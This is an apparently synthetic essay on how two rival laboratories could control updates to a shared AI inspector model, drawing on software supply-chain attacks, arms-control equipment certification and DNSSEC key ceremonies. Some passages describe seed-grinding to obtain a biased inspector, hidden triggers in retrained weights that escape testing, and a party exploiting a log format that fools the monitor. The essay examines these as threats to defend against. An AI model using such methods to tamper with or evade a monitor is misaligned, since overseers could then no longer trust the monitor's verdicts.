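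For its digital signature standard, NIST let the NSA choose the seeds from which a fixed procedure generated elliptic curves. Felten pointed out that if one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the NSA, the agency could find a weak curve by trying about a million seeds, and the procedure would still look random. There is no evidence that it did so. In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014) found that the amount of computation such a search takes depends on what the public demands before it accepts a curve.

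An updater could search in the same way when retraining the inspector. Suppose that chance differences between training runs give each run a 5 per cent probability of producing a version that raises noticeably more false alarms for B than for A. An updater who trains 20 versions and delivers the most lopsided has a

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 per cent

chance of finding at least one such version, and with 60 runs the chance is about 95 per cent. Each run follows the agreed recipe exactly. If B repeats the chosen run from the disclosed seed, it will get much the same model and find nothing wrong.

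A and B can close this route by making the seed together. Each picks a random number and sends the other its hash, then both reveal the numbers and combine them, so neither can steer the result. They must do this after fixing the rest of the recipe, and the updater must get only one run. Otherwise the updater can search for a result it wants by adjusting something else, such as which examples to leave out. The choice of examples is harder to settle, because it involves judgement and the contractor who trains the model will usually know more about it than either laboratory. NIST was in the same position as the laboratories when it came to elliptic curves. A and B would do better to agree in advance that the contractor must justify each choice, and that they will reject any unexplained choice even if nobody can show that it does harm.

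## Malicious changes by trusted maintainers

Even with an honest contractor and a seed that nobody chose, A and B could receive a harmful inspector if somebody else took over the contractor's position or acted through it. Attackers have done both to widely shared software, where a few people also make changes on behalf of many. A change usually reaches users in four steps:

1. A maintainer, one of the people in charge of the project, accepts the change into the source code.
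2. A build system turns the source code into the files that users install.
3. The maintainer or the build system signs those files.
4. Users' computers check the signature and install the files, often without asking anyone.

A valid signature does not prove that a version is harmless, because an attacker who gets in at the first or second step gets a valid signature through the normal process.

### Authority that maintainers gave away

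JavaScript developers share packages of reusable code through a registry named npm. According to CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*, the author of one package, event-stream, handed it over in 2018 to a user named right9ctrl, who had won his trust with a series of useful contributions. Event-stream had more than 1.5 million downloads a week, and nearly 1,600 other packages depended on it, according to *Compromised npm Package*.

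In early September the new owner made event-stream load a second package, which contained malicious code. The code looked for one bitcoin wallet program and tried to steal from it, and did nothing on computers without it. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting flatmap-stream package, versions* records that right9ctrl published a clean version on 16 September, so anyone who examined only the latest release would have found nothing wrong. Grander and Tal's *A Post-Mortem of the Malicious event-stream backdoor* reports that users of the older release line kept installing the malicious version, and that there were about 8 million downloads before the discovery.

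Whoever took over XZ Utils was more patient. XZ is free software for compressing files, and most Linux systems include it. Its founder, Lasse Collin, maintained it unpaid and largely alone. Someone using the name Jia Tan had begun contributing by late 2021, according to The Intercept (2024). In the spring of 2022, other accounts, possibly part of the same operation, complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to share the work. He replied that XZ was a hobby project and his capacity was limited.

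*Timeline of the xz open source attack* shows how Jia Tan's authority grew. In September 2022 Jia Tan was writing the plans for the next release, and in November Collin had bug reports sent to both of them. By 30 December Jia Tan was adding code directly. Much of Jia Tan's help had come outside the public mailing list, which made it harder for others to audit, as helsleym (2024) pointed out in *A backdoor in xz*.

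In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions that contained a backdoor. Part of its code was disguised as a test file in the project's source, according to ZeroSecurity (2024). Collin, who writes as Larhzu, states that Jia Tan created and signed both releases. The signatures were genuine and correctly identified a maintainer whom Collin had appointed. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

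### Authority that attackers stole

Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service got malicious code into official updates from SolarWinds, a Texas software company, without having to win anyone's trust there. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, names the service as the attacker. HSToday reports that it had entered the company's network as early as January 2019. The attackers inserted their code while the build system was assembling Orion, SolarWinds' network management software, and from March 2020 SolarWinds signed and shipped the result as a normal update. Nearly 18,000 customers received it, and the attackers then chose whom to spy on. SolarWinds put the number of customers hacked at fewer than 100, and the victims included nine federal agencies, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity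 incidents*.

Attacks on npm since 2025 have mostly relied on stolen credentials. In September 2025 a worm, Shai-Hulud, searched developers' computers for passwords and access tokens and used them to publish infected versions of those developers' packages. It infected more than 500 packages, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) notes that some belonged to the security company CrowdStrike.

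GitHub, which owns npm, decided to allow only three ways of publishing (*Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, 2025). Maintainers can publish from their own computers with a second proof of identity, or use tokens that expire after seven days. They can also use trusted publishing, in which npm accepts the release from a build system they have named in advance and no password is needed.

The old kind of token still worked in March 2026, when attackers targeted the lead maintainer of axios, a package with more than 100 million downloads a week. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces his account. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company, invited him to a convincing Slack workspace and arranged a video meeting with several participants. During the meeting he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date, and the "update" he installed gave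 them control of the machine. About two weeks after first approaching him, they published two malicious versions of axios. Users' computers installed these versions even though, as *axios Backdoored on npm* (Phoenix Security, 2026) points out, they had not come through the project's signed release process.

Trusted publishing would have made that theft harder, but attackers soon found ways to use it. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from the TanStack project in about six minutes. NVD's *CVE-2026-45321 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, states that the releases came through the project's legitimate publishing identity and that nobody had modified the publishing instructions. The attackers had contaminated material that the build system reused, and that system could publish to the registry without a maintainer's approval.

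In August, attackers published ten malicious versions of another package, all with valid provenance (a signed record of which source code and build system produced a release), according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The next month, somebody with access to a maintainer's account changed three lines of a project's release instructions so that any change to the main source code would start a release. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* quotes the security company CloudSEK on why the provenance was valid: "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest."

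The right to publish updates can also pass to a stranger through neglect. Until October 2026, npm identified a trusted build system by the name of its GitHub repository. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, anyone could claim the old name and gain the right to publish. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that GitHub has since changed the rules, and that nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw. An agreement between A and B that gave update rights to a named contractor could have the same fault if the contractor were later sold. Google avoids this problem by not letting the buyer of a certificate authority inherit its place on Chrome's list.

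### CrowdStrike's faulty update

An updater with enough reach can do great damage without malice. CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs deep inside Windows and gets two kinds of update. According to CrowdStrike's preliminary report, new versions of the program go to the company's own computers first, then to early adopters, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files that tell the program which behaviour to treat as suspicious used to go to everyone at once.

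On 19 July 2024 one of these files crashed Windows computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Customers who had deliberately stayed on an older version of the program also received the file.

A bug in CrowdStrike's automated check let through a file that the check should have rejected. The company released the file relying on tests from March and on three similar files that had since caused no trouble, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that files of this kind had not gone through the same tests and reviews as the program. Ten days after the crash, about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows machines were back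 online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The company then added tests, acceptance checks and more release stages, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

A and B could easily make the same distinction. They would probably test a retrained model for weeks but approve a new chip list entry the same afternoon, although a wrong chip speed can cause a false accusation against a laboratory just as effectively as a bad model can.

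### Which checks worked

In each attack below, someone outside the project discovered the malicious code, often because they happened to notice one of its effects. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the malicious code in XZ while investigating why logins on a test computer took about half a second longer than usual.

| Attack | How the attacker gained authority | Unnoticed for | Who noticed | Reach |
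|---|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | The author handed over the package | About two and a half months | A user who saw a strange dependency, according to Snyk | About 8 million downloads |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Broke into the company | About eight months from the first bad update | A security company that was itself a victim, according to GAO | Nearly 18,000 customers |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Helped for two years and became co-maintainer | 34 days | An engineer investigating slow logins | Mostly test versions of Linux systems |
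| axios, 2026 | Took over the maintainer's computer | About 40 minutes | Outside researchers and users | At least 135 systems among one security company's customers |
| TanStack, 2026 | Misused the project's release process | Under 20 minutes | An outside researcher | 84 versions of 42 packages |

The Reach column mixes different measures. Download counts don't show how many people were harmed; event-stream, for example, was downloaded 8 million times but harmed only users of one wallet. The figure of 135 systems for axios, which VentureBeat attributes to the security company Huntress, is certainly an undercount.

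InfoQ (2026) reports that TanStack has acknowledged that it needs better internal monitoring, because it learned of the attack from outsiders rather than from its own alerts. traeai's *Postmortem*, a copy of the project's account, adds that the attackers stole no npm tokens, so searching for stolen tokens would not have helped.

Security companies now scan new npm releases as they appear, so they find malicious ones in minutes instead of months. In October 2026 they caught a malicious release from the AI company Tensorlake about 11 minutes after publication, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). But these releases tried to steal passwords from every computer they reached, which is what scanners look for. Code that activates only on one target, as in event-stream, is much harder to spot, and there may be cases that nobody has found.

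Fast detection also doesn't protect people who install a malicious release before it is detected. Huntress saw the first axios infections 89 seconds after publication. A user who waited a day before installing each new release would have avoided the axios, TanStack and Tensorlake attacks, but not event-stream, SolarWinds or XZ. Waiting also delays security fixes, and it works only because other people examine the release in the meantime. A and B are the only users of their inspector, so a waiting period would protect them only if their own experts used it to examine the update.

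### Would more approvers have helped?

A second approver would probably have stopped the attack on event-stream, but the project had none. XZ had two maintainers, but Jia Tan could add code without approval. Requiring Collin's approval would have been a weak safeguard. He was short of time, he would have been judging the person he relied on most, and part of the malicious code was in a test file that could not be read as ordinary source code. He would also have approved only the source, while Jia Tan alone made the release files, which contained malicious code missing from the public source.

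At SolarWinds any number of people could have approved the source code, because the attackers changed it after that point. Suppose that an attack on the source gets past each reviewer 1 time in 10, independently, and that 1 attack in 50 goes through the build system instead, where no reviewer sees it. With k reviewers, an attack succeeds with probability

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1^k.

About 12 per cent of attacks get past one reviewer and 2.1 per cent get past three, but even ten reviewers still miss 2 per cent. Three tired reviewers who each miss half the attacks let about 14 per cent through, which is worse than one alert reviewer. If the second and third reviewers just follow the first, they add nothing. NIST's staff deferred in this way when they accepted the NSA's assurances about Dual EC.

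Having several maintainers helped less than it should have in the axios attack because they had unequal permissions. When users reported the malicious versions, the attackers used the lead maintainer's account to delete the reports. A colleague raised the alarm within about 80 minutes of the first release, but according to Datadog Security Labs, the hijacked account had higher permissions than his, so he could not revoke its access or stop the attackers from undoing his fixes. He had to ask npm to act, and npm removed the versions almost three hours after the first appeared. By then the attackers had what they wanted from the infected computers. Grafana Labs, a software company hit by the TanStack attack on 11 May, still had investigators going through its systems in June, according to its own review.

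### A small team behind the inspector

Suppose five engineers at the contractor understand how to retrain A and B's inspector. They would be better placed than Collin in some ways, because they would be paid and A and B would know who they were. But attackers also compromised SolarWinds, which had paid staff, and axios, whose maintainer was honest and well known. Background checks help guard against another Jia Tan, but not against an attacker who takes control of an honest engineer's computer.

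The team would also have few people who could check its work. It would welcome a sixth engineer who took on dull tasks such as maintaining the test set, and after two years that engineer might be the only person who knew what half the test files were for. A and B would each have a stronger motive to place or recruit such a person than almost anyone has to attack a compression program.

The rivalry between A and B could help them here. Collin had no reason to suspect his most useful helper, whereas A's reviewers would read a new version assuming that B might have influenced it. Two reviewers with opposed interests are less likely to approve a change without scrutiny than five close colleagues. To use this advantage, A and B would each need experts who could judge a retrained model without the contractor's explanation and who would examine the finished files that go onto the machine. If they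 approve only the training recipe, whoever runs the contractor's build system can still deliver something else, unless A and B rebuild the files separately and compare them.

Each laboratory should also be able to suspend a new version by itself, so that no single account can overrule the person who notices something wrong. However, a laboratory could suspend a sound version to avoid a "violation" finding it expects, and during any suspension the inspector must keep running the old version or stop.

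## Approving each equipment upgrade by consensus

A laboratory that can suspend a new version of the inspector never has to accept a change it opposes. Governments have a similar right under several arms-control treaties, which bar inspectors from using a new camera or sensor until the inspected states have had a chance to examine it.

### Why both sides want the last look

Suppose a country declares that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead, and an inspector from a rival country wants to check. A radiation detector could verify this, but its full readings would reveal the warhead's design. The two countries therefore agree on a device that shows only whether, for example, the amount of plutonium exceeds a threshold. An information barrier, which is a combination of hardware, software and procedures, keeps the full readings inside the device.

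The host, the country that owns the warhead, fears that the device will secretly store or transmit readings. The inspector fears that it will give false answers, for example by showing "yes" whatever the container holds. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes a process for each fear. In certification, the host satisfies itself that the device won't release sensitive information. In authentication, the inspector satisfies itself that the device's answer is true.

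Either process is fairly easy alone, but they conflict because the barrier that protects the host's secrets also hides the evidence the inspector would use to check the device. Each side also wants to be the last to examine the device in private, since whoever has it last can alter it. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, applies this even to shop-bought equipment, which the inspector must treat as the host's if the host buys it and keeps it until the inspection.

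A and B use the same machine to inspect each other, so each is both host and inspector. Each wants its own logs to stay private and the verdicts about the other to be true.

MacArthur and colleagues, of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, propose this procedure:

1. The two sides design the device together, and each keeps an identical reference copy.
2. The host certifies several copies.
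3. The inspectors choose one copy at random for use and at least one more to take home. The rest go into storage under both sides' seals, as spares.
4. The inspectors examine the copies they took home and compare them with the design.
5. Both sides test the device chosen for use, at the host's site, and then use it.

The host thus knows that it has certified whichever device the inspectors pick, and the inspectors never have to open the one that measures the warhead. If the host rigs k of n copies and the inspectors take m home, a rigged copy goes into use undetected with probability

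(k/n) × C(n − k, m) / C(n − 1, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This assumes that the examination at home always reveals the rigging. With ten copies and one taken home, the host's best plan is to rig five. It then succeeds 28 per cent of the time, but the inspectors catch it half the time. Taking three home cuts the host's best chance to 13 per cent. Its chance never falls below 10 per cent, because a host that rigs a single copy may be lucky.

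Laboratories have tried parts of this. A project by a Russian weapons laboratory and two American ones partly demonstrated joint development, and Britain and Norway began building a simple information barrier together in 2007 (UK government, 2010). But MacArthur and colleagues admit that the practicalities of random selection are poorly understood, and slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory call it "complex and expensive" and advise using it only when necessary. An American working group on information barriers first met in January 1999, yet nearly two decades later Tolk and Benz (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, still described satisfying both sides at once as a challenge.

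### Certifying an Open Skies aircraft

The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992 and in force since 2002, lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to observe military activity. A state usually brings its own aircraft, so the states it flies over have to trust that its sensors see no more than the treaty allows. Cameras may have a ground resolution no finer than 30 centimetres, so objects closer together than that blur into one. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that anyone can buy sharper satellite images. The treaty's main text, published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library as *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992), lets states use only sensors that every member can buy.

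A state that wants to replace a sensor must give 90 days' notice and have the new one certified before using it on an observation flight. An annex, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Open Skies Treaty*, lays down the steps:

1. At least 60 days ahead, the state announces a seven-day period for the certification. The others have ten days to say whether they will take part. Normally no more than 40 people come, and no more than four from any one state.
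2. At least 14 days ahead, the state sends the participants a description, photographs and operating instructions for each sensor.
3. The visitors examine the aircraft on the ground for up to three eight-hour periods. They may take measurements, and the host must open panels where necessary.
4. The aircraft flies over calibration targets, such as groups of black and white bars of different widths, while the visitors watch the crew operate the sensors.
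5. Everyone examines the results together and writes a joint report.

If the participants can't agree on the report, the aircraft may not make observation flights until they do. States that did not take part can't reject the conclusions.

Certifying one aircraft covers all others of the same model with identical sensors. To guard against later changes, the observed state may inspect a visiting aircraft before it flies, and any member that doubts a sensor may ask for a demonstration. When a flight produces two original recordings, the side that did not supply the aircraft chooses which one to keep, so the aircraft's owner cannot reserve the better one for itself.

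The Open Skies Consultative Commission, on which every member sits, can change the limits themselves, but only by consensus, which the treaty defines as the absence of any objection. The drafters evidently expected sensors to improve, because they exempted changes to the limits from the treaty's amendment procedure.

### The American refusal of 2018

The 1992 text of the Open Skies Treaty required black-and-white film for optical cameras. Members discussed the move to digital sensors for about a decade, according to Brookings' *The Case for Open Skies*. The head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that digital techniques would give Russia a significant advantage in gathering intelligence on American infrastructure. Brookings found this claim surprising, since American officials helped certify the sensors and the United States was developing its own.

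In 2016 members of the Open Skies Treaty approved a Russian digital camera for two types of aircraft. More than 70 experts from 23 states examined a third type of aircraft, the Tu-214, from 2 to 11 September 2018, according to Russian Aviation's *US certifies Russian Tu-214 aircraft for Open Skies Treaty flights* (2018). Only the United States refused to sign the report, according to Reif's *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (2018). The Russian official in charge said the head of the American delegation cited only "direct instructions from Washington". A week later, a senior State Department official told the Senate that the government had needed to consult more technical experts, but did not say what about. A Canadian-based analyst quoted in The Moscow Times saw no technical or treaty-related reason for the refusal, because the camera was the same as before.

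The United States signed on 24 September, 13 days after refusing. The delay had little effect on Russia because nobody made regular treaty flights that year. Georgia would not accept any plan for the year's flights that included Russia's requested flight over Georgia, according to BITS (2018). This dispute between two members stopped regular flights for all 34, until they agreed on 22 October on a plan for flights to resume in 2019. Flights stopped even though the treaty keeps a state's old flight quota in force if members can't agree on a new one.

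American politicians also linked sensors to unrelated complaints. According to The Moscow Times, a defence law of August 2018 withheld money for carrying out decisions to certify infrared and radar sensors unless Russia complied fully with the treaty. Washington's main complaint was that Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. Congress had also put conditions on money for the American aircraft's digital cameras. The White House had objected to an earlier proposal to ban their purchase, saying that it would stop the United States from keeping pace with Russia, according to the Arms Control Association.

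According to the reference article *Treaty on Open Skies*, President Trump announced on 21 May 2020 that the United States would leave the treaty because of alleged Russian violations. The withdrawal took effect that November and Russia left in 2021, and neither country could have vetoed the other's departure.

### Approving a description instead of a device

Inspectors from the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, may use only types of equipment that its member states have approved. The members approve a specification for each type, and an inspected state may exclude any item that doesn't match. Any state may also ban an item from its territory if it has been unable to examine the item beforehand.

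The specifications limit what the inspectors can learn. The OPCW's *List of Approved Inspection Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (2010) requires analytical instruments to be able to suppress information unrelated to the inspection and report only whether a listed chemical is present. The inspected state must be able to check these features when the equipment arrives. These requirements are close to the two-output rule that A and B want for their inspector.

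Changing the list has been slow. In April 2008, members asked for a review of the 1997 specifications. The Secretariat consulted scientific advisers, took comments from states and submitted a new version to the Executive Council, and the Conference of all members adopted it in November 2010. The new list included a miner's lamp and duct tape, which inspectors needed to seal their protective suits. The Secretariat had first asked for both in April 1999 but had not received approval.

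No single member had a formal veto in this case, because the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. Meanwhile, the Council changed the specifications for the main analytical instrument in 2007 and 2008, which shows that members could act faster on what mattered most to them. The duct tape decision probably took longer because few governments cared enough to press for it.

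Once a specification is in force, however, the Secretariat can buy new models that meet it and start using them after 30 days' notice. It did this in October 2023, and again in April 2026 with a head torch, a magnifying glass, a bag and an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device. States can contact the Secretariat to examine the items. The torch fell under the heading "miner's lamp", so a change that had previously taken more than 11 years took a month.

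The shortcut gives the Secretariat some authority to interpret the specification. The OPCW's *Invitation to National Authorities of States Parties to Familiarise Themselves* (2026) lists the AirTag as satellite positioning equipment, although it has no satellite receiver and relies on nearby Apple devices to report its location. The AirTag may still meet the specification, and states can examine it and object. But the Secretariat was the first to judge whether the new item fit the existing wording, much as the IAEA's Secretariat did with its State-level concept.

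The OPCW's instruments also depend on a reference database of chemical signatures. An instrument can't match a substance to a signature the database lacks, so whoever adds entries affects what inspectors find. A validation group reviews proposed entries, and the Executive Council approves them. The group held its 62nd meeting in September 2026, according to CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*.

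### Shared cameras and a network in test mode

In most of its inspections, the IAEA designs, builds and authenticates its own equipment, and the inspected state can then certify it. The Agency shares some cameras and electronic seals with two regional inspectorates: Euratom, which belongs to the European Union, and ABACC, which Argentina and Brazil set up to inspect each other. Sharing means a nuclear plant doesn't need a second set of equipment, but each inspectorate has to authenticate a device that the other may have supplied or serviced. This is easier than satisfying a host and an inspector, because both inspectorates mainly worry that the plant's operator will tamper with the device, whereas A and B would worry about each other.

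The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a network of about 300 sensor stations, although the treaty is not yet in force. In May 2026, Kondratenkov said Russia's position was that the network is operating in test mode and its configuration cannot change until the treaty enters into force. Entry into force could take a very long time. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counted eight states that still had to ratify the treaty, and Russia has since revoked its own ratification.

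The organisation that runs the network certifies stations when they meet its technical requirements, and it replaces ageing or outdated instruments at stations already in operation. Kondratenkov did not define "configuration". If he meant only the number, type and location of stations, which the treaty lists, Russia's position is compatible with this maintenance. If he also meant the instruments, Russia could use that position to challenge almost any upgrade.

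### What the veto buys and what it costs

Consensus makes it hard for one side to change a device secretly. Open Skies examiners could photograph the sensors and measure their resolution against a target. A state that later substituted a better lens risked discovery at the next inspection. Even a weak member has this protection, which it would lack if a majority or the device's owner decided on upgrades.

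However, a veto protects a state only if its examiners can recognise a reason to use it. Anyone can measure resolution, unlike the secret behind Dual EC's constants.

The delays vary greatly:

| Change | Who could stop it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| New model under an approved OPCW specification | An inspected state, on its own territory | 30 days' notice |
| Replacement of an Open Skies sensor | Any state that takes part in the certification | At least 90 days |
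| Russian Tu-214, 2018 | The same | 13 days beyond the examination |
| Revision of the OPCW's list, 2008–2010 | One-third of the members that voted, if consensus failed | 31 months |
| Duct tape for inspectors' suits | The same | More than 11 years |

The biggest drawback of requiring consensus may be that members can bring unrelated disputes into the decision. A veto over flights gives leverage to a state with a grievance, and Georgia had a serious one against Russia. Even when only two members must agree, they can trade one issue against another.

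MacArthur and colleagues point out that reciprocity discourages such behaviour, because the host in one inspection will be the inspector in the next. This pressure should be strong for A and B, since each depends on the inspector to watch the other, but it fails when one of them is cheating. If B has found a log format that fools the inspector, B gains by delaying the update that would fix this, and consensus lets it do so. Russia could still fly its two other certified types of aircraft while the Tu-214 waited, but A has no second inspector to use during a delay.

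### Software that changes every week

If the inspector needs a change every week and each approval takes 90 days, A and B could complete only four changes a year by approving them one at a time. If the approvals overlapped, about 13 would be in progress at any time, and examiners would have to test each new version without knowing which earlier ones would pass.

Checking a copy of an approved version is easier than approving a new one. Brotz distinguishes exact comparison, which checks a file bit by bit or by its hash against a trusted copy, from functional comparison, which checks that something new does everything agreed and nothing else. A and B can compare files exactly in seconds, and they need random selection only for the inspector's hardware. But the first trusted copy of every version must pass a functional comparison, and Brotz writes that many of the tools for this don't exist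 or are still under research, even for ordinary software and circuits.

A language model is even harder to check. Brotz's method starts with a list of permitted functions and forbids everything else. Engineers can write such a list for a circuit that compares a number with a threshold, but nobody can write one for a retrained model's weights. Three eight-hour days of tests would probably reveal a general fault but not a trigger that affects one kind of log. Brotz suggests measuring how often a comparison method catches deliberate alterations, with one organisation examining the other's work blind. A and B could do this by planting changes in trial versions for each other to find, which would at least show them how far they can rely on their approvals.

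They could also adopt the OPCW's distinction between a specification and the items that meet it. Once they agree how to measure a chip's speed, they could add a new chip to the reference list after a week's notice, during which both would measure it. They could approve a security patch nearly as fast if both laboratories can read the source code, build the program separately and get the same hash. Retrained weights and new written rules would need the longer examination and both signatures.

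Someone must then decide which track a change belongs on. If the contractor decides, it can relabel a contentious change as routine. If either laboratory can move a change to the slow track, each regains a veto over weekly maintenance, and B can use that veto to keep a useful loophole open for another three months.

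## Splitting custody of the signing key

If A, B or the contractor alone held the key that signs new versions of the inspector, that party could install one the others had never approved. The laboratories could instead divide control of the key among several outsiders, called custodians, and require a minimum number of them to act together, such as three of seven. Engineers call this an M-of-N rule. The operators of the internet's Domain Name System (DNS) have used such a rule, largely in public, since 2010.

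### One key for every signed name

The DNS translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. The root zone is a small file at the top of this system that lists the top-level domains, such as .com and .uk, and the servers that answer for each. The .com servers in turn list the servers that answer for example.com. A resolver, a program usually run by an internet provider, follows these referrals from the top down.

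The original design of DNS gave resolvers no way to recognise a forged answer, so an extension called DNSSEC adds signatures. The root's operators vouch for the public key of .com, the operator of .com vouches for the key of example.com, and the owner of example.com signs its address. The root has no parent to vouch for its public key, as Wijayatunga (2026) points out in *Root Zone KSK Rollover*, so resolvers have to hold a copy in advance. Anyone who had the matching private key could forge the whole chain for any name, though they would also have to get the forged answers to the victim's resolver. Many names are unsigned and many resolvers don't check signatures, so DNSSEC protects only part of the internet.

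Two organisations sign the root zone. ICANN, the nonprofit corporation that coordinates internet names, holds the root key, which signs only keys. Verisign, the American company that also runs .com, holds a second key that signs everything else in the zone. Verisign replaces its key every three months, and ICANN has to sign the new one with the root key.

### Inside a key ceremony

ICANN's affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) keeps the root key at sites in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Each site stores the key in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that use a key without revealing it. The modules are in locked safes inside locked rooms.

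ICANN manages the root under the name IANA. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 serving custodians from 17 countries, plus 12 reserves. Nobody directly affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign may serve. Each site has seven crypto officers, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the seven to activate a module. The officers' smart cards stay at the site in safe deposit boxes. Each officer keeps the key to a box but takes no part of the root key home. The policy sets the same PIN for every card, 11223344, and publishes it, so the PIN adds no protection.

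The other seven custodians hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups. Any five of them can rebuild that key if a site loses its working modules, and each must prove once a year that they still have their share. The encrypted backups stay in PTI's safes, so these custodians can't use the root key on their own.

Duane Wessels of Verisign describes a normal ceremony in CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023):

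1. A month or two ahead, Verisign sends IANA a file with the public keys that need signatures for the next quarter.
2. On the day, staff take a module, a laptop and the officers' cards out of the safes. The laptop starts from a DVD that nobody can write to.
3. The officers' cards activate the module.
4. The laptop displays the file's hash as a list of 32 words. A Verisign employee, who has shown identification and proof of employment, reads out the words for the file that Verisign sent, and everyone compares them with the screen.
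5. The module signs nine sets of keys, one for each period of about ten days in the quarter, and IANA returns the signatures to Verisign.

Everyone follows a detailed script, and witnesses note the time of each step on it. External auditors attend, and the public can watch a live broadcast. For the ceremony in Culpeper on 12 November 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) includes the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the laptop's operating system and the logs.

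### A stuck safe and a pandemic

In February 2020, staff preparing a ceremony in El Segundo couldn't open one of the safes. ICANN postponed the ceremony for a few days while a locksmith drilled into the safe. The delay didn't affect internet users, because ceremonies take place about seven weeks before the new signatures come into use.

In April 2020 the officers could not travel because of the pandemic, so several sent their deposit-box keys to the operator's staff, who used the cards for them while they watched online. The staff also produced signatures for three quarters instead of one. The operator had revised its policy that month to allow this. The current policy lets PTI sign further ahead if it reasonably doubts that it can hold later ceremonies, Verisign agrees, and executives on both sides approve. It does not require the officers' consent.

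The officers agreed to send their keys, and the alternative was to let the signatures run out. But during that ceremony, the operator's staff had everything they needed to use the root key, a situation the three-of-seven rule was meant to prevent. Cameras and witnesses were the main remaining safeguards.

### Changing the root key

ICANN planned to replace the original root key on 11 October 2017. Resolvers needed the new key beforehand, since any with only the old key would fail to look up names. Shortly before the date, reports from a new feature suggested that some resolvers weren't ready. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) describes the population that sent these reports as relatively small. ICANN postponed the change for a year, and its Board approved the new date, according to ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018). The change took place on 11 October 2018 with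 few problems.

The next change was due after about three years but took eight. The pandemic delayed it first. PTI then generated a key in April 2023 but abandoned it because the hardware modules were reaching the end of their supported life, according to NOG.fi. The manufacturer's product cycle forced PTI to change its plan, even though PTI controlled every other step.

PTI generated another key in April 2024 and published it in the root zone on 11 January 2025. Many resolvers accept a new root key automatically once they have seen it signed by the current key for 30 days. According to ICANN, more than 95 per cent of the resolvers that report their status had the new key by July 2026.

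The new key took over on 11 October 2026, as planned. Four days later ICANN announced that the change was complete and that it was assessing reports that some systems were affected, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes two of the problems users reported. Some mail servers on older versions of Ubuntu, a Linux system, stopped finding signed domains, and an ASUS router's firmware contained only the old key. PTI plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

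The automatic method is convenient, but it lets whoever controls the current key introduce the next one. If the inspector's machine worked the same way, its custodians could pass control to a new group without asking laboratories A or B, unless one of them noticed the new key during the waiting period and stopped it.

### Who decides what the root contains

When the ceremonies began in 2010, ICANN managed the root key "on behalf of the U.S. Department of Commerce", according to the practice statement quoted in DNSSEC Deployment's *Root zone KSK practice statement issued* (2010). The Department also had to authorise every change to the root zone before Verisign made it. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a diagram the government published in 2008, shows this step. It also shows a different way to split the root key, with several organisations each holding a fragment. The government did not adopt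 that split, and ICANN keeps the whole key in facilities it controls.

The Department had influence beyond its power to refuse. In 2005, after thousands of complaints, it asked ICANN to delay a decision on .xxx, a domain for pornography. ICANN rejected the domain in 2007 and accepted it only in 2011.

In March 2014 the Department announced that it would give up its role but would not hand that role to another government or an intergovernmental body. A group of 30 people from 13 communities, including governments, technical bodies and individual users, coordinated a plan (ICANN's *IANA Stewardship Transition Coordination Group Members*). The Department's contract with ICANN lapsed at the beginning of October 2016.

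| Task | Before October 2016 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Check requests to change the root zone | ICANN, under contract to the Department | PTI, under contract to ICANN |
| Authorise each change | The Department | Nobody outside ICANN |
| Edit, sign and distribute the file | Verisign, under an agreement with the Department | Verisign, under an agreement with ICANN |
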